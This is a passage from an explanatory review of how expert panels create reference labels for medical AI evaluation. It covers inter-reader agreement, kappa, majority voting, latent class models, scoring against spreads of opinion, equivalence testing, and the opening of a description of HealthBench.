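Panels most often had three members, and only 16% of the studies that reported panel size used five or more. In 63% of the studies, all the members had the same expertise. Members with different training may weigh the same evidence differently. Rick, Mallett and colleagues (2020), in *Test evaluation trials present different challenges for trial managers*, describe a trial of MRI for chronic pelvic pain in which panel members could disagree despite having decision rules. They suspect that the members' specialist training and the way staff presented the information both contributed.

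The label also depends on what the panel sees. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, five emergency specialists saw only the ECG tracing, not the patient's symptoms or blood results, so they could not have recognised a heart attack that did not show on the tracing. In *Taking a closer look*, a trial of an app for urgent care, three general practitioners saw the patient's notes and, if available, a later survey of the patient. The researchers removed the treating doctor's diagnosis and prescriptions because the trial was testing that diagnosis.

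Kellerhuis and colleagues sorted the panels by how they reached a decision.

| Procedure | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Members judge separately, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines their answers | 33% |
| Members discuss every case | 27% |
| Members judge separately, then discuss the cases on which they disagree | 11% |
| Members judge separately, and another expert decides the disputed cases | 8% |
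| Unclear or not reported | 21% |

**Adjudication** is any procedure in which readers resolve their disagreements to produce one label. It can supply a large share of the labels. In *Doctor's Orders* (Schweikhard, Kosanke and colleagues, 2024), two radiologists checked the chest X-rays of 477 patients for seven diseases. They agreed completely on 274 patients and reread the other 203 patients' images together. These joint readings produced 119 of the 226 abnormal findings in the final reference standard.

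Some researchers drop the disputed cases instead, as the developers of the Moscow mammography system did. Kellerhuis and colleagues advise against this because it removes the hardest cases and makes the index test look more accurate than it is.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two readers will sometimes agree by luck, so the percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading. **Kappa** corrects for this:

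kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two radiologists each read 100 X-rays and each call 50 abnormal. They agree on 90 images, 45 abnormal and 45 normal. If each had picked 50 images at random, they would have agreed on about half, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Now suppose the two readers look for a rarer finding, which each reports on 10 of the 100 images. They agree on 5 abnormal and 85 normal images, which is 90% again. But if each had flagged 10 images at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the images, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The lower kappa reflects a real problem, since the readers agree on only 5 of the 15 images that either flagged.

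Kappa also falls as the disease becomes rarer, even if the readers' skill stays the same. Two readers who each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and whose errors are unrelated, have a kappa of 0.64 if half the patients have the disease and 0.25 if 5% do.

In *Towards a New Standard*, a study of a microscope for use during breast cancer surgery, two pathologists agreed on whether a specimen was suitable for assessment in 98.6% of 146 evaluations (kappa 0.65) and on whether it contained a tumour in 97.3% (kappa 0.94). Agreement on suitability was higher but had the lower kappa because, judging by these figures, the pathologists called only about 2% of the specimens unsuitable. Two kappas are therefore hard to compare without knowing how common each finding was.

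### What a majority vote does to faint lesions

Suppose three readers work separately. Each detects 80% of clear lesions and 30% of faint ones, and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, the panel's results are as follows.

| | One reader | At least two of three | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lesions detected | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Faint lesions detected | 30% | 22% | 66% |
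| Healthy patients flagged | 5% | 0.7% | 14% |

The vote removes nearly all the false alarms and finds more of the clear lesions than a single reader does, but fewer of the faint ones. A majority vote of seven readers would find only 13% of the faint lesions.

Some panels combine majority voting with discussion. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a lesion entered the reference standard if two of three physicians had marked it, and all three met to discuss any lesion that only one had marked.

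### Two panels read the same chest X-rays

Researchers need a second panel to find out whether a panel's labels are reproducible. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) set up two panels from a total of nine radiologists. Three radiologists from each panel checked each of 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals for six findings.

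The three readers then discussed their disagreements online. In each round, they took turns in random order, labeling the image again and leaving comments. They could see one another's earlier labels and comments but not names. After two rounds, a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

The two panels never spoke to each other. This matters because members of a single panel will agree after a discussion whether or not their answer is right. The table shows agreement between the panels as Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

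| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader positive | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Majority votes agreed better than single readers did on every finding. Discussion improved agreement a good deal further for fractures and fluid, but hardly at all for three other findings. For nodules, it made agreement slightly worse because one panel more often chose "hedge", which the researchers counted as positive.

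Readers disagreed about fractures mainly because some had overlooked one. Those readers usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out, so counting a fracture as real if any reader reported it worked as well as a discussion. Fluid in the lungs is a matter of degree, and readers used different thresholds. Duggan and colleagues recommend the "any reader" rule for fractures, and agreed definitions followed by discussion for fluid and an enlarged heart.

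Even after discussion, one panel labelled 25 to 66 more images positive than the other for every finding except fractures. The same AI output would therefore have scored differently against each panel. The researchers had no CT scans to show which panel was closer to the truth.

### Five expert standards for the same lung cancers

*Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance* (Huh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) checks labels based on expert opinion against diagnoses established by other tests. The study used chest X-rays from 50 patients with lung cancer confirmed by tissue and 50 people with normal CT scans. Ten chest radiologists read the X-rays, and their readings were used to create five reference standards: the most experienced reader's opinion, a majority vote of seven, a discussion between two colleagues, a discussion among three, and a latent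 class model fitted to all ten readings.

None of the five found more than 73% of the cancers, but they all rarely flagged healthy people. Ten other radiologists then read the same X-rays, first unaided and a month later with a commercial AI. The table shows how their readings, and the AI's own, scored against each standard.

| Reference standard | Share of cancers it detected | Radiologists' sensitivity, without → with AI | Radiologists' specificity, without → with AI | AI alone: sensitivity, specificity |
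|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue and CT | | 66.4% → 72.8% | 94.2% → 97.7% | 82.6%, 100% |
| Most experienced reader | 70.2% | 77.3% → 80.7% | 88.2% → 88.8% | 87.0%, 86.6% |
| Majority of seven | 68.8% | 83.8% → 86.6% | 87.9% → 87.3% | 94.6%, 85.5% |
| Discussion between two | 62.2% | 84.6% → 88.5% | 84.7% → 85.0% | 97.5%, 83.5% |
| Discussion among three | 60.4% | 84.8% → 88.5% | 84.9% → 85.2% | 94.1%, 82.1% |
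| Latent class model | 72.6% | 83.2% → 88.3% | 89.6% → 90.8% | 97.4%, 90.0% |

The AI flagged none of the 50 healthy people, yet its specificity against the majority vote was only 85.5%. The vote had labelled about 16 patients with cancer as healthy. The AI flagged roughly 10 of them, and each counted as a false alarm. Scoring against the vote also raised the AI's sensitivity from 82.6% to 94.6%, because the cancers the vote identified were mostly the easy ones.

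The AI's benefit also looked much smaller when measured against the panels' majority vote. Its help raised the radiologists' sensitivity by 6.4 points when tissue results were the standard. With the majority vote as the standard, sensitivity rose by only 2.8 points and the gain in specificity disappeared.

The ranking of the five standards is uncertain because there were only 50 cancers, and the latent class model beat the majority vote by about two. The healthy group had entirely normal CT scans, so the panels, unlike doctors in a clinic, had few harmless nodules to mistake for cancer. Two of the researchers had received grants from Lunit, which makes the AI.

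### Pathologists disagree too

Tissue was the deciding evidence in the lung study, but pathologists also judge tissue by eye. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight experts with a median of 34 years' experience examined slides of 792 skin lesions from eight German hospitals. They classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, ordinary mole or something else.

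All eight doctors agreed on 424 lesions (53.5%), and at least five agreed on 720 (90.9%). Kappa was 0.70 overall but 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma, where all eight agreed on only 10 of 73 cases. A third of invasive melanomas up to 1 mm thick had no majority diagnosis, compared with under 4% of thicker ones. Screening mostly finds these thin melanomas, so the labels are least reliable for the cases that matter most to early-detection AI.

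For the 72 lesions without a majority, the most experienced pathologist decided alone. That pathologist labelled 37 of them (51%) as invasive melanoma, compared with 23% of the lesions with a majority. Those 37 made up almost a fifth of all the invasive melanoma labels. Disputed lesions may really include more melanomas, but this pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the other seven, so a different tie-breaker would probably have called fewer of them invasive.

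The panel also disagreed with the hospital's pathologist on 118 lesions (14.9%), and in 11 of these cases all eight experts agreed with one another. An AI study that took its labels from routine reports would have labelled about one lesion in seven differently from the panel. The disagreement rate was 5.7% at a hospital where two pathologists must confirm every melanoma, and 17.5% to 19.3% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. The hospital with the two-pathologist rule also used extra stains and preoperative imaging, so the second pathologist may not explain the whole difference.

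Some disagreement arises because doctors' estimates fall on different sides of a cut-off. In *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms*, six pathologists estimated what percentage of tumour cells carried PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose cancer drugs. Their estimates were closely correlated (0.95). When the researchers grouped the percentages into three categories, agreement (kappa) was 0.87 for tumours at 50% or above but 0.56 for those below 1%, where a difference of a few cells can change the category.

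### Does discussion improve the label?

Discussion can help because a reader can show colleagues something they overlooked. In the chest X-ray study, two radiologists would have outvoted a third who thought a heart was enlarged, but the third measured it against the width of the chest and convinced them.

The argument against discussion is that doctors also give way for worse reasons, such as a colleague's seniority or confidence. Duggan and colleagues hid the readers' names to reduce this "dominant voice" effect. Most studies cannot show whether it occurred, and the lung study by Huh and colleagues only hints at it. The three radiologists who discussed their readings found 60.4% of the cancers, while majority votes of three found 65.3% on average, with almost the same specificity. But only one group of three discussed its cases, and it may have found fewer cancers because its members were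 weaker readers.

Discussion can also produce inconsistent labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two trainees graded arthritis on 50 knee X-rays that already had labels in a public database. Their kappa before discussion was 0.18 on the five-grade scale. They then settled their differences without a fixed rule, so two images with the same initial ratings could end up with different grades. The final grades alone don't show how much the three had disagreed.

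The new labels changed the result of an experiment in which 51 high-school students read the X-rays with and without an AI. Scored against the database labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help. The new panel graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance.

Baltay and colleagues had trained the AI on labels from the same database, so students could score points by copying the AI's mistakes. The database may therefore have made the AI's help look more useful than it was, the opposite of what the panel's labels did in the lung study. The researchers do not claim that their panel was more accurate, and a kappa of 0.18 would hardly support that claim.

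### Larger panels and different members

Adding readers to a majority vote helps less than one might expect. In the lung study, majority votes of three readers found 65.3% of the cancers, and majority votes of nine found 68.0%. Eight of the 50 cancers were invisible on the X-ray, so readers could have found those only by luck, however many there were.

*Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) simulated panels whose members estimated each patient's chance of disease from the results of four imperfect tests. The typical error in the index test's estimated sensitivity was about 8 percentage points whether the panel had 2, 3 or 10 members. The accuracy of the four tests made more difference. The index test's true sensitivity was 80%, and the panels' estimates of it ranged from 49% to 73% when each of the four tests was 70% accurate, and from 60%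 to 77% when each was 80% accurate.

The simulated experts could misjudge the evidence, but they never overlooked any of it or spoke to one another. The result therefore applies best to panels that assess a file of test results. Where readers can overlook findings, as with fractures, an additional reader does help. Adding an overconfident expert reduced the error in some scenarios and increased it in others.

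More senior labelers aren't always more accurate. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), clinicians, students in medical professions and AI researchers looked for false statements in AI-written medical answers, and the clinicians caught the smallest share. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one relevant web source for each answer, so the instructions may explain the difference better than training.

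### Safeguards

The panel should not see the AI's output, but in 18% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, the panel saw the result of the test being evaluated. Some researchers argue that experts need all the available information to make the best diagnosis. Kellerhuis and colleagues think it is hard to predict whether showing or withholding the result does more harm, and recommend withholding it as a precaution.

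Researchers should not compare an AI with the same doctors who set the labels. Suppose an image is so ambiguous that each reader picks one of two labels at random. A member of a three-person panel will agree with its majority 75% of the time, because their own vote counts towards it. An outside doctor or an AI will agree 50% of the time. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* avoided this by using two senior radiologists who had taken no part in the initial readings and had not seen the AI's output.

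Researchers can measure a panel's reproducibility without a second panel judging every case, by having two panels judge some of the same cases. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a blocked or overly open ear passage, two panels of three divided the patients between them, but both judged 20 of them. Researchers can also check cases on which everyone agreed. In the ECG study, a cardiologist decided the tracings that had no majority and reviewed a random sample of those the majority had called negative.

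A panel can leave a case undecided when its members disagree. In *Diagnostic impact and reproducibility of p53 immunohistochemistry in Barrett's oesophagus*, a Dutch panel required unanimous agreement when three pathologists reviewed a slide, at least 75% agreement when four did, and at least 70% when more did. Slides without enough agreement went to four more pathologists, and the panel labelled any that were still unresolved "equivocal".

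Researchers should publish every individual reading. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five experts discussed each image until they were unanimous and kept no record of their first opinions, so nobody can calculate how much they disagreed. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis* describes reliability testing as "not applicable" because the labels came from consensus, although its three radiologists had first read every X-ray separately and could have compared those readings. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) ask dataset creators to release the separate readings, because a majority vote gives an image that 6 of 10 experts called positive the same label as one that all 10 did. With the separate readings, other researchers can try a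 different voting rule, remove one reader to see whether the result changes, or score an AI against how the experts' opinions were split.

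## Scoring an AI against a spread of opinions

Researchers who keep each doctor's separate reading can work out how much disagreement among doctors limits any score, give more weight to the better readers, or score an AI against the whole range of opinions. They can also test, without an agreed label, whether the AI disagrees with doctors more than doctors disagree with one another.

### How disagreement limits a doctor's score

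In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat a doctor's answer as the toss of a biased coin. If a share p of doctors give the majority answer for an image, another doctor with similar training will give it with probability p, so that doctor's expected accuracy against the majority label is also p. The standard error of that accuracy over N such images is √[p(1 − p)/N].

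If a doctor has a 60% chance of matching the reference label on each of 100 images, the expected score is 60, with a standard error of about 5. The probability of scoring 80 or more is about 0.00002, compared with 0.99 if each match has a 90% chance. A doctor can therefore score 60% without being worse than the panel. Someone who guesses scores 50% on average, so a test of disputed images barely separates experts from guessers.

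The limit applies to individual doctors, and an AI can exceed it without knowing any more medicine. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would call a certain X-ray abnormal. A random panel of five would label it abnormal 68% of the time. An AI that always gives the more popular answer would match such panels 68% of the time, while a single radiologist would match them only 54% of the time. (The figure is below 60% because a small panel sometimes departs from the majority view of the profession.)

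Disagreement does even more damage to F1, a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. If a share m of the images is abnormal, a doctor's expected F1 is

F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p).

With p = 0.9, this is 0.90 if 50% of the images are abnormal, 0.64 if 10% are and 0.15 if 1% are.

### Testing the limit on 500 chest X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues checked the model on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had labelled each image, and three others had read the same images. The researchers also gave the X-rays to GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini. The table shows F1 against the majority label from the five radiologists, grouped by how the five had voted.

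| Finding | Vote | Images | Three radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes, wires and other devices | 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| | 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| | 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| | 4–1 | 196 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| | 5–0 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 3–2 | 106 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
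| | 4–1 | 125 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| | 5–0 | 269 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Averaged over all findings, radiologists and models had nearly the same F1 on images with a 3–2 split. The radiologists' accuracy on those images was 63%, close to the 60% that the coin model predicts. On unanimous images the radiologists did much better than the models, most clearly for devices, where the models made many errors on images that no radiologist found difficult.

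Pooling all 500 images can hide such a gap. For an enlarged heart, the overall F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.68 for the radiologists and 0.66 for Gemini 3. The ranking of two models can also differ between disputed and unanimous images. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on images with a 3–2 split and worse on the unanimous ones.

The pattern is weaker than these examples suggest. Only about six of the 162 unanimous images for an enlarged heart were abnormal, so a few mistakes account for the 35-point difference in F1. The radiologists and Gemini 3 differed by 7 points in accuracy on those images. The gap also did not always narrow on disputed images. GPT-5.1's accuracy for an enlarged heart was 10 points below the radiologists' on the 3–2 images and 8 points below on the unanimous ones.

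The researchers also analysed some 200,000 mammograms, but those results are weak evidence of how well radiologists perform. The researchers had no independent reader, so they simulated one by picking at random from the readings that had produced the label. This simulated radiologist was bound to score 100% on images where all the readings agreed.

### Reporting results by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever the experts' own scores are low. The results for each group should include the number of images, the share of positives and the number of readers per image. For yes-or-no questions, they advise against judging a model by an overall score below 80%.

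This takes no extra effort once the readings exist, and it would have revealed the models' poor performance on devices. But it works poorly with few readers. If 60% of radiologists would call an image abnormal, two readers will agree 52% of the time, three will all agree 28% of the time, and five 9%. In a study with two readers, the "unanimous" group will therefore contain many images that radiologists as a whole would disagree about.

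Unanimous readers can also be wrong. If a panel unanimously cleared the eight cancers that were invisible on the X-rays in the lung study, those wrong labels would count among the most certain. Reporting only the unanimous group would also repeat the mistake of dropping disputed cases. The results for the disputed group show how little researchers can learn from the majority label about an AI's performance on those patients, and measuring it requires other evidence, such as CT or biopsy.

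### Giving better readers more weight

A majority vote counts a careless reader as much as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each reader's error rates without knowing the true labels. It is a latent class model in which the readers take the place of the tests. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, set out a recent version. The basic algorithm has four steps:

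1. Guess the label of each image by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true. Estimate how common the condition is, and how often each reader is right about abnormal and about normal images.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each image is abnormal.
4. Return to step 2 with the probabilities in place of the guesses, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is Bayes' theorem. If μ is the estimated share of abnormal images, then

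probability of abnormal = μ × P₁ / [μ × P₁ + (1 − μ) × P₀],

where P₁ is the probability of the readings if the image is abnormal, found by multiplying the readers' individual probabilities, and P₀ is the same for a normal image.

Suppose three radiologists read 2,000 X-rays, half of them abnormal. On both abnormal and normal images, reader A is right 90% of the time and readers B and C are each right 70% of the time. Their errors are unrelated. The researchers see only the readings.

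| Readings | Images | Probability that the majority is right, first round | Probability that the majority is right, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 900 | 99% | 98% |
| Only C disagrees | 420 | 87% | 90% |
| Only B disagrees | 420 | 87% | 90% |
| Only A disagrees | 260 | 68% | 38% |

In the first round, A matches the majority on 1,740 images (87%), and B and C each match it on 1,580 (79%). These figures overstate how accurate B and C are, because both count as matching the majority on the 260 images where they outvote A. When A alone disagrees, the odds that B and C are right are (0.79/0.21)² ÷ (0.87/0.13) = 2.1, a probability of 68%.

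The second round uses those probabilities instead of the votes, and estimates A's accuracy at 85% and the others' at 74%. The odds in favour of B and C fall to 1.5. After more rounds, the estimates settle at the true values of 90%, 70% and 70%. The odds are then (0.7/0.3)² ÷ (0.9/0.1) = 0.6, so A's opinion outweighs the other two combined. The resulting labels are right for 1,800 images, compared with 1,736 for the majority vote.

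Bonagiri and colleagues keep the probabilities instead of rounding them to a label. An AI that agrees with B and C against A would get 0.38 of a point for that image instead of the full point it would get under a majority vote. They also show why majority votes make rankings of AI systems unstable. If a label depends on one vote, leaving out that reader can reverse it, and enough reversals can change which AI ranks first.

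Like other latent class models, the algorithm treats errors that readers share as evidence of accuracy. It also assumes that a reader is equally accurate on every abnormal image, although even good readers are more likely to miss faint lesions.

STAPLE is the equivalent for outlines that readers draw on images, such as the border of a tumour. It estimates how accurately each reader draws and, for every point in the image, the probability that it lies inside the true border.

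### Averaging over plausible diagnoses

Skin conditions are harder to reduce to a vote, because a dermatologist who sees only a photograph usually gives a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions in order of likelihood. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, used photographs for which several dermatologists had each made such a list from a set of 419 conditions.

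The usual way to turn several doctors' ranked diagnoses into one label is to give each condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, then choose the condition with the most points. In one case with six dermatologists, if tied conditions share a rank, haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, gets 3.5 points (30% of the total) and melanoma, a dangerous cancer, gets 3.3 (29%). The label is then haemangioma, and an AI that lists it among its top three diagnoses gets full marks even if it leaves out melanoma.

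Stutz and colleagues treat the 30% and 29% as estimates that might have been different with other dermatologists. A computer draws 1,000 plausible sets of percentages scattered around them and checks whether the leading condition in each set is among the AI's top three. The AI's score for that case is the share of sets in which it is, and the average over all cases is its *uncertainty-adjusted accuracy*. In the melanoma case, an AI that omitted melanoma scored 0.70 under one statistical model of the rankings and 0.52 under another. An AI that listed both conditions scored 1.00 and 0.99.

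The spread of the draws depends on a setting for how reliable the dermatologists are. The data do not determine this setting, so the researchers repeat the analysis over a range of values. In the 2023 version of the study, the usual method typically overestimated performance. At a middle setting, top-three accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, and the leading diagnosis was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. In the 2025 revision, performance can also change by several percentage points.

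Stutz and colleagues distinguish two reasons for uncertain labels. *Annotation uncertainty* comes from having too few readers, or careless ones, and better labelling reduces it. *Inherent uncertainty* arises when the image doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, and adding readers doesn't remove it.

Suppose five radiologists split 3–2 in favour of "abnormal". If every possible split in the wider profession was equally likely beforehand, there is a 66% chance that most radiologists would say "abnormal", so an AI that gives that answer scores 0.66 out of 1. If 500 radiologists split 300–200, the chance is almost 100% and the AI scores almost 1. The larger panel removes nearly all the annotation uncertainty, but about two fifths of radiologists still disagree with the label.

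The researchers also accounted for inherent uncertainty by requiring the AI's top two or three diagnoses to match the dermatologists' top two or three. Scores fell sharply, and the ranking of the four AI systems changed. With only a few readers, inherent uncertainty is hard to tell apart from uncertainty caused by reader error, since a 3–2 split could mean an ambiguous image or two inattentive radiologists.

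### Scoring against the share of votes

A simpler method draws no samples and labels each image with p, the share of readers who call it abnormal. Lionetti and colleagues use an AUROC that accepts such labels. For every pair of images in which the AI ranks image j above image i, it adds pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) to a total. It then divides the total by the sum of p over all images times the sum of (1 − p) over all images. If every p is 0 or 1, the result is the ordinary AUROC.

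Suppose that 100%, 60%, 40% and 0% of readers call four X-rays abnormal. Three AI systems rank them differently.

| The AI's order, from most to least suspicious | Ordinary AUROC, majority labels | AUROC from shares of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 60%, 40%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 60%, 100%, 40%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 100%, 40%, 60%, 0% | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The second AI ranked a disputed image above one that every reader called abnormal, which doesn't lower its score under majority labels. The third ranked two images in the wrong order when the readers were almost evenly divided on both, which lowers its score sharply under majority labels. Scoring against shares of votes reverses the order of these systems. Even a perfect ranking scores only 0.84 against shares of votes here, so such scores are comparable only within one set of images.

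When Lionetti and colleagues compared four standard image-recognition networks on skin lesions and chest X-rays, switching to this kind of score often changed which network ranked first. The rankings were also more stable when the researchers resampled the readings. But a share of votes is a rough probability, since with three readers it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The skin lesion ratings also came from students.

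Majority labels also distort calibration, the match between an AI's stated confidence and how often it is right. If an AI gives many images an 80% chance of disease, 80% of them should show disease. Developers often correct an overconfident model after training by rescaling its outputs to fit a set of labelled cases. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that doing this with majority labels can worsen calibration against the readers' actual opinions. If readers split 70–30 on a group of similar images, every image in the group gets the same majority label, and the correction pushes the model's confidence towards 100%. In the paper's demonstration, the calibration error fell from 3.3% to 1.1% against majority labels but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% against the readers' opinions.

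An AI can be calibrated against the spread of opinions rather than the majority label, and this takes surprisingly little data. On a set of everyday photographs with about 51 labels each, using one randomly chosen label per photograph left a calibration error of 1.5%, the same as using all of them, while using majority labels left 4.3%. The medical evidence is weaker, because Tao and colleagues had no separate readings for their skin images and simulated nine dermatologists instead. The simulated disagreement depended only on the disease, not on how difficult the image was.

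### Comparing the AI with each reader in turn

Researchers can also compare the AI with the doctors themselves instead of judging it against a fixed standard. In a *leave-one-out* comparison, they set aside one doctor, combine the others' opinions into a reference, and score both the AI and that doctor against it. They repeat this for each doctor. No doctor's own opinion counts towards the reference used to score them, so the AI and the doctor face the same test.

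*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) applied this method to 78 cases that patients had photographed themselves. Three dermatologists had each given up to three diagnoses per case. The AI was compared with each dermatologist on each case, for 234 comparisons in total, and could give only as many diagnoses as that dermatologist had.

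| Measure | Dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis that either colleague listed | 74.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
| First choice was on either colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis that both colleagues listed | 30.8% | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| First choice matched the colleagues' combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 17.1% |

Gemini matches the dermatologists on the two strict measures and scores below them on the two lenient ones. The strict measures still distinguish a better model from a worse one, since GPT-4o-mini scores far lower on them. But the half-point difference in the last row is about one comparison in 234, and with 78 cases, chance could produce a gap of several points in either direction.

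The cases were also unusually difficult. The public data merged the three dermatologists' lists into one, and Dolphin and Knowles could separate them for only 78 of 318 suitable cases. The dermatologists had been less sure about these 78 than about the rest. Dolphin and Knowles also chose cheap and mid-priced models, so the results understate what AI could do.

### The interchangeability test

Leave-one-out comparison shows how an AI scores next to a doctor, but doesn't set a limit on how much worse the AI may be. The statistician Nancy Obuchowski and colleagues developed a test that does. *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* explains it for two kinds of scan. Researchers measure how often readers agree when all use the current scan, then how often they agree when one switches to the new scan. If switching adds little disagreement, the two scans are interchangeable.

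With an AI, the question is whether it can replace one of the readers:

equivalence index = agreement between two doctors − agreement between a doctor and the AI.

Suppose three radiologists agree with one another on 82%, 80% and 78% of images, an average of 80%. The AI agrees with them on 79%, 77% and 75%, an average of 77%. The index is the difference, 3 percentage points. Before the study, the researchers must decide how much extra disagreement they will accept, for example 5 points. The AI passes if the upper end of the index's confidence interval is below that limit. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, which tested a shorter scan of the spine, obtained its interval by randomly resampling the patients 1,000 times and recalculating the index each time.

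For measurements such as angles, the index compares squared differences. Suppose two doctors' measurements typically differ by 4 degrees, a squared difference of 16, and the average squared difference between the software and a doctor is 20. The index is then 20 − 16 = 4, and its square root is 2 degrees. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, which compared two X-ray views of children's hips, required the upper confidence limit on this square root to be below 3 degrees. *Can an artificial intelligence powered software reliably assess pelvic radiographs?* used the index to compare software with three human readers.

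The result depends on the margin, which is a matter of clinical judgement. The kind of disagreement also matters. An AI could agree with radiologists as often as they agree with one another and still be worse, if it disagrees by missing tumours while they disagree about harmless scars.

### An AI that makes the doctors' mistakes

An AI that shares the doctors' errors passes both tests. Suppose 1,000 X-rays include 100 with cancer, and radiologists all miss the same 30 cancers because they don't recognise an early sign. Any two radiologists agree on 900 images, including those 30. An AI trained on their labels also misses those 30 and agrees with each radiologist on 900 images, so its equivalence index is zero.

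A second AI reads the images as the first does, except that it recognises the early sign and flags the 30 cancers. It agrees with each radiologist on only 870 images, and its index is 3 points. With a margin of 2 points, the second AI would fail and the first would pass, even though the second is more accurate. Leave-one-out comparison would also favour the first AI, because both colleagues cleared all 30 images.

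Interchangeability is a reasonable aim where doctors are known to be accurate and the AI would save their time, but a poor one where doctors often miss the disease, as with faint infections at the root of a tooth.

### The same readers under different conditions

Agreement with doctors also depends on which doctors take part and how they work. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, estimated how often one AI would agree with a qualified reader who had not taken part in the study. Five readers had marked cell nuclei on breast cancer slides, first without help and later with another algorithm's suggestions on screen. The analysis covers 1,144 spots on the slides, and the AI had detected a nucleus at 593 of them.

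The readers agreed with the AI 54.7% of the time in both conditions, but this does not show that the suggestions made no difference. In the 5,188 instances where the same reader judged the same spot both times, 19.6% switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the AI. The 515 switches towards agreement and the 503 away from it almost cancelled out.

The 54.7% also depends heavily on which spots were chosen. Without suggestions, readers agreed with the AI at 87% of the spots where it had detected a nucleus and at 19% of those where it had not. If spots with a detected nucleus had made up four fifths of the sample instead of about half, overall agreement would have been about 73%.

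Estimates for a new reader varied just as much, from 41% to 64% depending on how strongly Olayinka assumed the AI's answers were related to the readers', and from 50% to 65% depending on which of the five slides he left out. The difference between the two conditions stayed within about one percentage point throughout. The suggestions may still have had an effect, because the readers always worked without them first and practice may have offset it.

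## Physicians as judges of language-model answers

When an AI reads a scan, researchers can compare its result with a label. A language model's answer to a patient's question may run to 300 words that are mostly correct but include some irrelevant material and one dangerous sentence. A biopsy cannot show whether such an answer was good, and two good answers may have almost no sentences in common. Researchers therefore ask physicians to list what a good answer should contain, and then check each answer against the list.

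### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, does this on a large scale. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench. The rest came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from common Google searches about health.

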